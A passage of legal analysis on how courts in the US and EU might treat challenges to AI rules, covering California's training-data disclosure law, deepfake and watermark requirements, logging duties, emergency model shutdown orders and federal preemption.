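The test a court chooses often decides the case, and that choice has become harder to predict. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a requirement to notify customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed radiation guidelines. But courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller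 glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation.

The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading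 advertising. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI in the appeal could undo other existing and future laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that supports AB 2013 by arguing that the public needs the information to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

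A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosure suggests which disclosure requirements courts may uphold. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that large companies must still report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But the judges found that requiring companies to report emissions by suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violates the First Amendment. The ruling is consistent with Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that legislators should require facts, not judgements. Requiring a mark on AI-generated pictures would fit that advice, because the mark records a fact about the company's own product.

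California's laws on election deepfakes did worse in court. AB 2839 banned some deceptive election content and required labels on satire, while AB 2655 made large platforms remove or label such content. Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025. He held that AB 2839 violated the right to free speech and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In an earlier ruling, he had objected that AB 2839's required label would have filled the screen of one satirist's video. California appealed, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed a brief against the state.

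These cases had reached the following stages by late 2026:

| Californian law | What it requires | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Summaries of AI training data | In force; xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal, and it had not ruled by 28 November | Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* |
| AB 2839 and AB 2655 | Labels on, or removal of, election deepfakes | Struck down in August 2025; appeal under way in March 2026 | Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press |
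| SB 253 and SB 261 | Reports on emissions and climate risk | Partly blocked on 9 November 2026 | Morrison Foerster |

None of these cases concerns a hidden mark in AI output. The deepfake laws either restricted content or required a visible message on top of it, so their defeat is weak evidence of how courts would treat a mark that viewers can't see.

### Are a mark, a log and a stop control speech?

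Courts have treated computer code as speech when people publish it to communicate ideas. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence, though the court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code can be speech, but held that the government has more freedom to regulate what a program does than the ideas it expresses.

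A company might argue that a mandate forces it to speak, because writing code is a form of speech. Apple made this argument in 2016 after the FBI obtained an order requiring it to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the argument remains untested. Accepting it would have very broad consequences, because it would also cast doubt on the requirements for CALEA's intercept software and the V-chip.

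Of the three AI features, an invisible mark is the most likely to count as speech, because it contains a statement, even if only software can read it. But the statement is factual and doesn't interrupt the picture or sound. California's marking law also excludes text, which avoids the harder objection that the state is influencing an author's choice of words.

A challenge to the hidden mark looks fairly weak. The challenger's best argument would be that the mark achieves too little. *Central Hudson* requires a law to directly advance its purpose, so a court could give weight to evidence that forgers can easily remove marks and that viewers rarely check them. The state could answer that marks still help catch people who don't bother to remove them, and that platforms must start showing provenance data to users in January 2027.

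A First Amendment challenge would be stronger if the law required a warning that reflected the government's opinion. The industry group NetChoice is challenging mental health warnings on social media because it says they make platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A required mark that identified the user would also be vulnerable, since the Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in 1995.

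A free speech challenge to a logging requirement looks weak as long as the company keeps the log private. Privacy is a better objection. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to contest an inspection before a neutral decision-maker. The hotel owners had not challenged the duty to keep the registers. A court might therefore uphold a requirement to keep AI logs but forbid officials to search them on demand.

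A free speech challenge to requiring the ability to stop a model also looks weak, because that ability is a technical function. An order to use it is more open to challenge, because it would shut off a product that people use to write and to find information. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech.

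*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a ruling that personalised social media feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests, not free speech. A chatbot also responds to its user, but it composes new sentences, so the ruling only partly supports regulating chatbots.

Courts could uphold a genuine safety order even if a model's output is speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted that the government's concern was data collection, not the content of the videos. But an order to stop a model because officials disliked its political answers would face strict scrutiny and probably fail.

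### Could a company resist an emergency shutdown?

The Constitution forbids the government from taking property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a hearing. To decide how much process is due, courts weigh what the owner could lose, how likely a mistake is, whether more safeguards would prevent it, and how urgently the government needs to act.

In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials shut down a coal mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger. The law required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and a shutdown order lapsed after 30 days unless they held a hearing.

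The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly let a company ask DHS to reconsider an order and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, so a due process challenge to the whole scheme looks weak. A challenge to a particular order could be much stronger, because DHS can defeat a request for reconsideration by not answering it, and orders have no end date. The longer a shutdown lasted without a hearing, the harder it would be to justify as an emergency measure.

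Due process also forbids laws so vague that people can't tell what they require. The bill's "loss-of-control scenario" is open to this objection because it could cover almost any unintended goal. But xAI's vagueness argument against AB 2013 failed at the first stage. Bernal thought the phrase "high-level summary" was clear enough because a detailed list followed it. He also refused to rule on how the law would treat licensed models, because xAI had not shown that it had any. A company would therefore do better to challenge the shutdown definition after receiving an order than in advance.

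Property claims look even weaker. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes xAI's claim that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets by making it reveal them. A shutdown order, by contrast, reveals nothing to competitors and lets the company keep its model. In a 2002 case about a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that temporarily losing the use of property isn't automatically a taking. Even if a company won its claim, a court would normally award compensation rather than end the shutdown.

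A company would have fewer ways to challenge an order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. If that order relied on the Export Control Reform Act, as seems likely, the usual federal law on reviewing agency decisions didn't apply, because Congress exempted export controls from it. The company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the Commerce Department had clearly exceeded its powers. The House bill expressly lets companies appeal, so the power it creates is safer for them.

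### Can Washington override state rules?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order alone cannot. In his order of 11 December 2025, Trump therefore told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome.

The task force could argue that a state law unduly burdens trade between states, but this challenge looks weak as long as California treats local and outside AI companies alike. The argument has some appeal because companies may find it easier to mark everyone's output than to mark only Californians'. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states.

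Companies can also sue without the government. Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* reports that xAI filed a separate complaint against Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026.

Section 230, an existing federal statute, gives challengers a better basis. Mendez used it to strike down AB 2655's duties on platforms. Platforms might also use it against California's provenance rules for 2027, though a duty to display data already attached to a file seems easier to defend than a duty to find and remove deceptive posts. Section 230 would help AI providers less, because their own systems generate the content they have to mark.

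A new federal statute could override the state rules completely. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a shorter version from the final bill, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts. Later proposals have combined limits on state laws with new federal rules. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a June 2026 draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years and require the largest developers to undergo independent audits.

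A document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013 and part of California's watermarking law among the rules the draft would override. But the draft leaves states free to regulate the "use or deployment" of AI. Courts would have to decide whether a watermark requirement counts as such regulation, since an engineer can train a watermark into a model or add it later in the software that produces the output.

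Many proposals also exempt "generally applicable" state laws, which don't single out AI. LawAI expects courts to disagree about what this phrase means. Its example is a Tennessee law that bans unauthorised copying of an artist's voice by any technology, but which legislators clearly passed because of AI. A rule requiring only AI systems to mark their output would almost certainly not qualify. If Congress passes a clear override, a state marking law would have little chance of surviving, however courts rule on the free speech claims.

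### How would a challenge differ in Europe?

The EU has no equivalent of the American compelled speech doctrine. A company would more likely argue that a requirement is disproportionate, meaning that it doesn't achieve its aim, that a less burdensome rule would work as well, or that its burden outweighs its benefits. The deadline for asking the EU's courts directly to annul the 2024 AI Act has passed, so a company would normally have to raise its argument in a national court, which can refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

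That court usually gives legislators wide discretion over technical and economic choices, so a challenge to the marking rule looks weak. The rule already limits the duty to what is technically feasible and exempts systems that only help with editing.

Data protection gives challengers a stronger argument. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecommunications companies keep records of nearly everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. The law didn't cover their content, but the judges still considered it a disproportionate interference with privacy. The AI Act's logging duty is much narrower, because it applies only to high-risk systems and serves mainly to monitor how they work. A law that made chatbot providers keep every user's conversations for the police would be much harder to defend.
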